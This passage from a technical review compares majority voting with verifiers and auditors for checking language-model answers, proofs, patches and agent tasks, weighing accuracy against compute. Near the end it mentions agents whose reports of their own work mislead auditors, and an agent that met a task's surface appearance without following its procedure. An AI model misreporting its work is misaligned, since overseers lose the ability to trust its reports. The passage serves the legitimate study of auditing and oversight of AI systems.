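With the values from the earlier example (ε = 0.2 and q = 0.1), a majority that leads by one vote is wrong 26% of the time. A majority that leads by three votes is wrong 11.2% of the time, and a unanimous vote of nine workers is still wrong 10.0% of the time. An auditor that is wrong 15% of the time would therefore improve on the one-vote majorities, but do harm if it could also overrule the wider ones. This is a good reason to audit only the one-vote majorities, but they make up only about 8% of nine-worker votes and contain less than a fifth of the errors.

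Even when samples disagree, the right answer may not be among them. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, took votes over 16 samples from three open-weight reasoning models on 150 contest mathematics problems. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 samples only 43% of the time. An auditor that chooses among existing answers can't correct the other 57% of wrong votes.

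Ma and Zhang also tried generating new answers. They collected eight more responses and replaced the vote's answer if at least six agreed on a different answer. When the same model wrote programs and the system ran them, this corrected 2.59 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong. Eight more ordinary attempts by the model changed very little. A stronger second model corrected more answers, but combining the two models was not clearly better than a vote among the second model's eight responses alone, which takes far less compute.

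The system could also respond to disagreement by taking more votes. Bahuguna tested an agreement gate that does this. It was more accurate than a flat vote over 32 samples, by 0.6 points for Qwen and 0.9 points for Llama, but it used 26% and 43% more samples, respectively.

Disagreement can trigger an audit only if the workers reached their answers separately. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that a single round of debate among seven judges removes the disagreement that would prompt a check. A system should therefore compare answers before the workers read each other's reasoning.

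### A verifier for one-vote majorities

In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026), a panel of seven judges, including GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi-K2.6, voted on whether programs were correct, and an extra verifier settled the close votes. Seven other models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, wrote the 3,241 programs for HumanEval+ and MBPP+ tasks.

The verifier decided only when the judges split four to three, which happened for 16.2% of the programs. This raised accuracy from 82.44% to 85.62%. Using the verifier on the same share of programs, chosen at random, raised it only to 82.74%, because a single replaced vote can't overturn a wider majority.

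But the verifier ran the first fifth of each task's own tests instead of calling a model. This took 49 milliseconds, compared with 5.72 seconds for one judge call, so skipping it on most programs saved almost no time. The verifier also had the unusual advantage of never rejecting a correct program, because a program counted as correct only if it passed all of the task's tests, including those the verifier ran.

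Running the same tests on every program, with no judges, was 87.60% accurate, and the best single judge was 87.16% accurate. Both beat the panel with its verifier and used much less compute. On the split votes, the tests were right 81.7% of the time and the panel 62.1%. The published totals imply that the tests were also more accurate on the other votes, at about 89% against 86%, so restricting them to split votes lost some accuracy.

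Of the panel's 569 errors, 370 were outside the close votes, so even a perfect verifier for close votes would have raised accuracy only to 88.6%. Limiting an auditor to disputes makes sense if the auditor uses a lot of compute or is less accurate than the vote on undisputed cases, but neither was true here.

### Auditing the step where solutions diverge

An auditor that compares whole solutions has to read all of them, even if they differ in only one step. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called AgentAuditor that reduces this reading.

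AgentAuditor splits each solution into steps and merges steps with similar meanings, which turns the solutions into a tree that branches wherever they stop matching. At each branching point, the auditor reads the shared steps that lead there and the next few steps on each branch, then picks a branch. It continues down the tree until it reaches an answer. In one example, three agents worked out how many pizzas to buy. One agent added slices from pizzas cut into 12 to slices from pizzas cut into 8, and another counted a person who wasn't eating. The auditor rejected both branches at the steps with the mistakes and reached the third agent's correct answer.

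Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on branches from problems with known answers. They balanced these branches so that the auditor couldn't learn to follow the more popular one. They tested it on four existing multi-agent systems, using Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks and MMLU, a set of exam questions.

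| System | Majority vote | Judge that reads everything | AgentAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Debate | 56.3% | 55.9% | 59.9% |
| DyLan | 56.0% | 55.5% | 59.4% |
| GPTSwarm | 56.7% | 55.7% | 59.8% |
| AgentPrune | 56.1% | 56.2% | 58.8% |

The gain was much smaller for a stronger worker. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, where the vote was already right 92% to 94% of the time, AgentAuditor added 0.4 to 0.7 points. In a separate breakdown of GSM8K results, it recovered the right answer in 65.4% of the cases where the majority was wrong but some agent was right, and it overturned 2.7% of correct majorities. At those rates, gains and losses cancel when correct majorities are about 24 times as common as the wrong ones it could repair.

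AgentAuditor used 973 tokens per problem, 45% fewer than the 1,762 used by the judge that reads everything. These counts leave out the writing of the original solutions, since only 105 of AgentAuditor's tokens are output, far too few to contain them. By default, three agents work for three rounds, so they may write nine solutions before the audit starts. If the judge's input holds three complete solutions, each is about 550 tokens long, and nine take about 5,000. On that estimate, AgentAuditor reduces the whole system's token use by about 12%.

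The agents could use those 973 tokens to write almost two more solutions and add them to the vote, but Yang and colleagues gave every method the same solutions. Their experiment shows that a local audit is better than a full reading, but it does not test whether a local audit is better than more votes.

AgentAuditor was also tested on two question-answering benchmarks, with three agents that worked independently. On questions where the agents disagreed, it raised accuracy from the vote's 24.6% to 31.9% on MuSiQue and from 44.0% to 50.7% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The judge that read everything gained one point on MuSiQue and lost more than two on TriviaQA.

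On MuSiQue, the agents were unanimous on 40% of the questions but right on only 37.6% of those. These unanimous mistakes made up more than a third of the vote's errors. Across all questions, including the disputed ones, 83% of the vote's errors were on questions where no agent had the right answer.

*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) applies selective checking while the worker is still solving the problem. The system proposes several next steps, discards those that break simple rules, scores the others and varies the number of verifier calls with its uncertainty. On MATH, it was more accurate than voting and best-of-N and made 44% fewer verifier calls. The comparison matches generation compute but counts verifier calls separately, so voting got no extra compute to match what the verifier used. The formula also contradicts Qu's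 explanation that close scores call for more checks, because it assigns more checks when the scores are further apart.

### Close contests between programs

Two correct programs can look very different, so a system can't tell from their text whether they agree. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, look for close scores instead of different answers. The model compares two of its own solutions at a time and rates each from 1 to 10. The system first compares every solution with at least two others. It then ranks the solutions and uses the remaining comparisons on pairs with nearly equal scores. Wins count in proportion to the difference in ratings, so a 9 against a 3 counts six times as much as a 6 against a 5.

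GPT-OSS-20B wrote 16 solutions to each of the 131 competitive programming problems in LiveCodeBench-v6. The system then used 48 comparisons to choose one solution per problem, which the paper calls a "3x" budget because it allows three comparisons per solution. On the hard problems, the chosen solution was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 40.2% for a single attempt. This gain of 23.7 points took 64 calls per problem, while the baseline used one.

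Choosing close pairs raised accuracy over all the problems to 76.3%, from 72.5% with random pairs, a difference of about five problems. But the system makes all 48 comparisons even on easy problems, where a single attempt is already right 99.3% of the time. Stopping early on those would save a lot of compute.

Singh and colleagues did match the number of calls when they compared this method with rating each solution separately. With 64 calls, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on the programming benchmarks with pairwise comparisons and 33% with separate ratings. Separate ratings often failed to distinguish the solutions. On one problem, 12 of the 16 solutions received the maximum score, although only four were correct. Matching the number of calls doesn't account for the longer input in pairwise comparisons, each of which includes two solutions.

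The method also improved the choice among eight patches that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for each issue in SWE-bench Lite. The chosen patches resolved 33.3% of issues, compared with 28.3% when each patch was rated separately and 26.3% when the first patch was used. Comparisons can still favour the more elaborate solution. For one issue in Django, a web framework, the model rejected a short, correct patch in favour of one that changed two files and introduced new faults.

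Singh and colleagues did not test voting with the same 64 calls. They consider it unsuitable for programs, but they also tested their method on the AIME and HMMT mathematics contests, where voting is easy. Their baselines there were a single attempt and separate ratings, so it is unclear whether 48 comparisons help more than 48 extra votes.

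## Withheld answers and work that cannot be put to a vote

Most of the comparisons so far treat a missing answer as a wrong one. In practice a wrong answer can do more harm than none, and then a system does better if it sometimes declines to answer. Other tasks produce proofs, patches or reports, where two good outputs rarely match, so a vote has nothing to count. Both cases seem to favour an auditor, which can reject work and doesn't need matching answers. A vote can also decline to answer, and it competes with an auditor better than one might expect.

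### Precision and the share of tasks answered

Results for a system that can decline to answer should include both its *precision*, which is the share of submitted answers that are right, and the share of tasks it answers. Answering fewer tasks usually raises precision. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and declining earns nothing, the system should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). With L = 4, that threshold is 80%.

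A voting system can withhold an answer when its samples disagree. On a two-answer task with a solve rate of 60%, two independent samples agree 52% of the time, and the shared answer is right in 69.2% of those cases. The system could instead use those two calls to draw one sample and audit it. If the auditor accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, it passes 66% of samples, and 81.8% of those are right. In this example, the audited system answers more often than the vote, and a larger share of its answers are right.

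At a solve rate of p, the odds that an answer is correct are p/(1 − p). Agreement between two samples squares these odds, while an audit multiplies them by τ/f, the auditor's acceptance rate for correct answers divided by its acceptance rate for wrong ones. The auditor therefore gives higher precision when τ/f exceeds p/(1 − p). The ratio τ/f must exceed 1.5 at a solve rate of 60% and 9 at a solve rate of 90%. In the second case, an auditor that accepts 90% of correct answers must accept fewer than 10% of wrong ones.

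If two samples never give the same wrong answer, matching answers are always right. Answering only when the two samples agree then covers 36% of tasks with perfect precision, which an auditor that ever accepts a wrong answer cannot reach.

### Certified answers against unanimous votes

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* compares the two ways of declining. In its main setup, Qwen3-14B answers a question and gpt-oss-20b rewrites the answer as a chain of steps, each justified by a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Qwen3-14B then judges the steps in parallel, and a further call discards petty objections. The system can repair a rejected chain a limited number of times. It certifies the answer if the whole chain passes and declines otherwise.

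In the test, the pipeline ran three times on each of 100 GPQA questions. The worker's first answer was right 56.3% of the time. The pipeline certified an answer in 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of those answers were right.

The pipeline wrote 44,761 tokens per problem and a single worker sample wrote 5,284, so about eight samples would produce the same amount of output. A vote that answered only when all eight samples finished and agreed also answered 35% of the questions, with a precision of 82.9%. The difference in precision is 4.8 points, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the experiment doesn't show which method is more precise.

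Counting only output tokens leaves out most of what the pipeline processes, because its many calls read 71,628 input tokens per problem, compared with 795 for a sample. With input and output tokens combined, the pipeline uses as many tokens as 19 samples do. The results also depend on how the vote treats samples that never reach an answer.

| Method | Share answered | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Certified chain | 35% | 87.6% |
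| 8 samples, all finished and unanimous | 35% | 82.9% |
| 8 samples, unanimous among those that finished | 57% | 82.5% |
| 19 samples, unanimous among those that finished | 47% | 85.1% |
| 30 samples, unanimous among those that finished | 41% | 92.7% |

Ignoring unfinished samples instead of counting them as disagreement let the eight-sample vote answer 22 more questions, and it got 18 of them right.

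Per 100 questions, the 19-sample vote submitted 40 right answers and 7 wrong ones, while the pipeline submitted about 31 and 4. The vote therefore scores higher unless the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 3.5 times the credit for a right one. A 30-sample vote answered more questions than the pipeline and had higher precision, but used 1.57 times as many tokens.

The pipeline may still have an advantage where errors are very harmful. It can resolve an objection by recording an extra assumption, such as a choice of units. Of the 54 certified answers that needed no such assumption, 52 were right, compared with 40 of the 51 that needed one. A system that submitted only the answers without an added assumption would answer 18% of attempts with a precision of 96.3%. The strictest vote over 30 samples, which counted unfinished samples as disagreement, answered 21% with a precision of 90.5%.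 Both precision figures come from few questions, and the 54 certifications include repeats of the same question across runs.

On the AIME 2025 problems, certification raised precision from 48.9% to 94.7%, but the pipeline certified only 19 of 90 attempts. On an easy part of MATH-500, certification raised precision from 96.7% to 98.5%, and the pipeline declined 13% of attempts. The study did not run a vote on either set.

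### Attempts that never reached a judge

A pipeline like this can decline to answer even when its auditor has found nothing wrong. Of the 300 attempts on GPQA, 112 ended in an execution error, nearly always because an agent got stuck in its loop.

A separate diagnostic run used Qwen3-14B in every role, including rewriting, and completed 88 of 100 problems. In 52 of the 88, the rewriting model produced only malformed chains, so there was nothing to pass to the judges. In another 15, the rewriting model itself rejected the work. The judges therefore received a chain in only 21 cases. The output was often malformed because the model put the label of a fact where the answer belonged, which happened in 117 of 277 responses.

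Replacing only the rewriting model with gpt-oss-20b raised the share of attempts certified from 14.5% to 30.0% and precision from 81.0% to 90.0%. A malformed chain for a correct answer has the same effect as a false rejection, because it lowers the true accept rate after the system has spent compute on the attempt. A more reliable rewriting step could therefore improve the pipeline's performance relative to the vote without changing its judges.

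Matching the answer key also doesn't show that a chain is sound. GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model from OpenAI, read all 105 certified chains without the key and accepted 71. It rejected 25 chains whose final answers were right. Some of these rejections may be mistakes, since Terra was given only a shortened version of each chain and no human or formal proof checker reviewed its verdicts. But if a user wants a sound argument rather than just an answer, the 87.6% figure probably overstates how often the pipeline delivers one.

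### Auditing proofs

When the required output is an argument, the system can't vote by counting matching answers. Extra samples then help only if the system has some way to choose among them, since picking one at random is no better than drawing one. By the earlier four-call formula, two audited samples beat a single sample at any discrimination J above 0, so the more meaningful comparison is with spending the same budget on a longer attempt or a better worker.

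*Hard2Verify* measures how well models audit difficult proofs. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, and mathematicians marked each of the 1,860 steps. They judged 58% of the steps correct. A solution counts as correct only if every step is, and the published rates imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were correct.

The rates for whole solutions are more informative than the rates for steps because, as explained earlier, a model can mark more steps correctly than it wrote correctly and still not be a good auditor. The last column in this table follows from the other rates and the 42 correct solutions.

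| Auditor | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | J | Accepted solutions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 93.7% | 0.79 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 90.5% | 0.71 | 69% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.1% | 79.7% | 0.68 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.6% | 58.9% | 0.56 | 39% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.6% | 16.5% | 0.14 | 24% |

Before any audit, 21% of the solutions were correct. Among the solutions GPT-5 accepted as auditor, 78% were correct, while the share among those Llama-3.3-70B accepted stayed close to 21%.

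These figures probably overstate what a system with a single worker would gain. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were fully correct, and its mistakes were the easiest for the three frontier auditors to catch. Part of an auditor's success therefore comes from telling a weak worker's solutions from a strong worker's. Choosing between two solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder, because both GPT-5 and Gemini itself caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's work.

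A single long audit helped gpt-oss-20b more than repeated short ones. When the model audited with little reasoning, taking a majority vote among as many as 16 audits made no meaningful difference. Letting it reason at length in a single audit raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected. The two methods weren't matched on tokens.

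### Rejecting a proof on one objection

A majority vote among audits fails when most audits miss the error. If an auditor accepts 95% of correct proofs and 60% of wrong ones, and its verdicts are independent, a majority vote among many audits will probably accept a wrong proof.

| Rule | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 95.0% | 60.0% | 0.35 |
| Majority of three audits | 99.3% | 64.8% | 0.34 |
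| All three audits must accept | 85.7% | 21.6% | 0.64 |

When only one audit finds the error in a proof, the majority outvotes it, so majority voting accepts more wrong proofs than a single audit does. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite rule, which rejects a proof if any audit finds an error. On 300 graded olympiad proofs, this rule improved steadily with more audits, while majority voting barely changed.

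Under this rule, every extra audit also adds a chance of rejecting a correct proof. In the example above, J peaks at about 0.70 with five audits. With twelve, the system accepts almost no wrong proofs but rejects nearly half of the correct ones.

Huang and colleagues improve the audit by changing how much of the proof each check examines. Their progressive method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops once it finds an error. With up to seven checks per proof, GPT-5-mini rejected 81.6% of the wrong proofs in a set of 1,000, compared with about 66% for a single check, as implied by the published scores. The share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 91.7% to 85.0%, but J still rose from about 0.58 to 0.67.

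Some of the lost proofs may not have been correct. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 of GPT-5's apparent false rejections and concluded that in 9 of them GPT-5 had found a critical error that the benchmark's graders missed. Another 9 were based on minor faults, and only 2 were baseless. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were baseless, so a weak auditor does discard correct proofs. The review covered only rejected proofs. Accepted proofs may also contain errors that the graders missed, which would make the auditor's false accept rate higher than reported.

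They also applied the method to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview as both worker and auditor. The worker revised its proof after each rejection.

| Method | Score out of 42 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 13 | 129,000 |
| Revision with 12 audits of the whole proof | 17 | 1,310,000 |
| Revision with progressive audits | 22 | 985,000 |

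The token counts give input tokens less weight because they are priced lower. Progressive auditing beat repeated auditing with fewer tokens, but it used 7.6 times as many as a single attempt. The comparison doesn't include a longer attempt with the same number of tokens, and one set of six problems is a small sample.

### Confirming the objection before rejecting

The structured audit in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, described earlier, makes pessimism less harmful because it tests each proposed error and rejects a proof only if it confirms that one is real and serious. Checking a specific objection is easier than judging a whole proof. On FirstProof-Eval, a set of research-level proofs, gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

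The paper measures cost in expert time. If a share p of the candidate proofs is valid, the number of accepted proofs an expert has to read for each valid one is

1 + (1 − p)f / (pτ),

which is 1 divided by the precision. Suppose one candidate in ten is valid and the auditor keeps 95% of the valid ones. With the rejection rates measured on FirstProof-Eval, an expert would read about 7.1 proofs per valid one after a vote among 16 audits, 5.0 after the structured audit, and 4.6 after the version with a trained error checker.

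The number of candidates doesn't appear in the formula. Drawing more samples may produce more valid proofs, but it also produces more invalid ones, and each valid proof takes as much expert time to find as before. When expert time is scarce, a better auditor can reduce the time spent per valid proof, which more samples can't do.

The structured audit still beats voting at equal compute when input tokens are counted. But each rejection threshold was set using the valid proofs in the test set itself, so results would probably be somewhat worse on new proofs.

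The paper also describes cases with frontier models. In one, the structured audit found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. Human readers and 12 rounds of AI review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed it. The case suggests a different kind of audit can find what repeated reviews miss, but the paper doesn't report how much compute the audit used or how many false alarms it raised.

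### How strictly to filter patches

Patches for software issues are as hard to vote on as proofs. In Iyengar's SWE-bench Verified test, using the auditor to filter a single attempt lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, so the auditor must have accepted about 77% of the correct patches.

This score counts a withheld patch as a failure, although a team might prefer no patch to a faulty one. The filter withheld 7.4 correct patches per 100 attempts. If it also withheld about 34 wrong patches, half of the total, it would be worthwhile when the harm from a wrong patch is more than about a fifth of the benefit from a correct one.

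With more attempts, filtering helps even when a wrong patch carries no extra penalty. The table compares two invented auditors on an issue that the agent resolves 32.5% of the time. The lenient one accepts 95% of correct patches and 60% of wrong ones, and the strict one accepts 70% and 20%. The system submits a random accepted patch, or nothing if the auditor rejects them all.

| Attempts | No filter | Lenient auditor | Strict auditor |
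|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5% | 30.9% | 22.8% |
| 2 | 32.5% | 39.7% | 37.3% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 43.0% | 52.4% |

Strict filtering raises the maximum achievable precision but makes it more likely that no patch passes. Each additional attempt reduces that risk. Iyengar's planner made the same choices with the real auditor.

An auditor can also look better on a benchmark than it is at choosing between patches for the same issue. Iyengar's auditor gave higher scores to patches for easy issues, whether or not the patches were correct. Its AUROC was 0.79 across all issues but 0.75 within a single issue, which is where the system has to choose.

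### Inspecting the result instead of the transcript

An agent's account of its work can mislead an auditor, as the reports in Arslan's supply chain did. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by having the auditor inspect the computer on which the agent worked. A manager sets one subtask at a time, an executor carries it out, and the auditor checks the resulting files, programs and screens with tools that can't change them. The auditor reads the executor's short report, which helps it find the relevant files, but never sees the transcript. The manager's record includes only facts the auditor has confirmed.

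In one task, the agent had to change a document's heading styles through a word processor's menus. Working alone, it edited the file directly, stopped when the headings looked right, and scored zero. With the harness, it used the menus, and the auditor read the file to confirm the style of all 15 headings. That result scored 0.89 out of 1.

Ma and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks of long computer tasks, with Qwen 3.7-Plus in every role.

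| Benchmark | Agent alone | With the harness | Tokens compared with the agent alone | Auditor's share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times | 19.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer | 38.1% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times (output only) | 24.8% |

The auditor used fewer tokens than the executor on all three, with a λ of roughly 0.25 to 0.7. But none of these comparisons removes only the auditor, so the gains could also come from the manager's record or from giving the executor a fresh context for each subtask. They also don't show what the agent alone would achieve with the same number of tokens.

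As a rough bound, if an agent passes 51.8% of tasks on average, two independent attempts include a success on at most 76.8% of them. On WeaveBench, even a perfect choice between two attempts would fall short of the harness's 80.7%, though two attempts use slightly fewer tokens. On OSWorld 2.0, three attempts with a perfect selector could reach 8.2%, about the same as the harness, again with slightly fewer tokens. The case for the harness is strongest on Terminal-Bench, where it solved more tasks with fewer tokens.

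The extra compute also depends on the worker. On 17 game tasks from WeaveBench, the harness raised Qwen's average use from 10.7 to 34.3 million tokens per task but lowered Claude Opus 4.7's from 16.5 to 11.1 million. Both models scored higher with the harness. Ma and colleagues suggest that a stronger model needs fewer rounds of correction.

An auditor can save effort by inspecting the computer only when necessary. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the auditor starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions that omits its plans. If these aren't enough to judge the result, it looks at earlier screenshots, and only then runs commands or operates the programs itself. Checking whether an order went through may take one look at the order page, even if placing it took many steps.

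With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the agent completed 55.9% of the desktop tasks in OSWorld-Verified and took 28.5 steps on average. The auditor's verdicts were correct 83.1% of the time and took 17.4 steps. On phone tasks, the agent completed 62.1% in 23.6 steps, and the auditor was correct 93.1% of the time in 16.5 steps. Cui and colleagues take this as evidence that such tasks are easier to check than to do. The step counts support them, if a checking step uses about as much compute as a working step. The success rates are harder to compare because a verdict has only two possible values. If the auditor judged these same desktop attempts, it would have been right 55.9% of the time by accepting every one.
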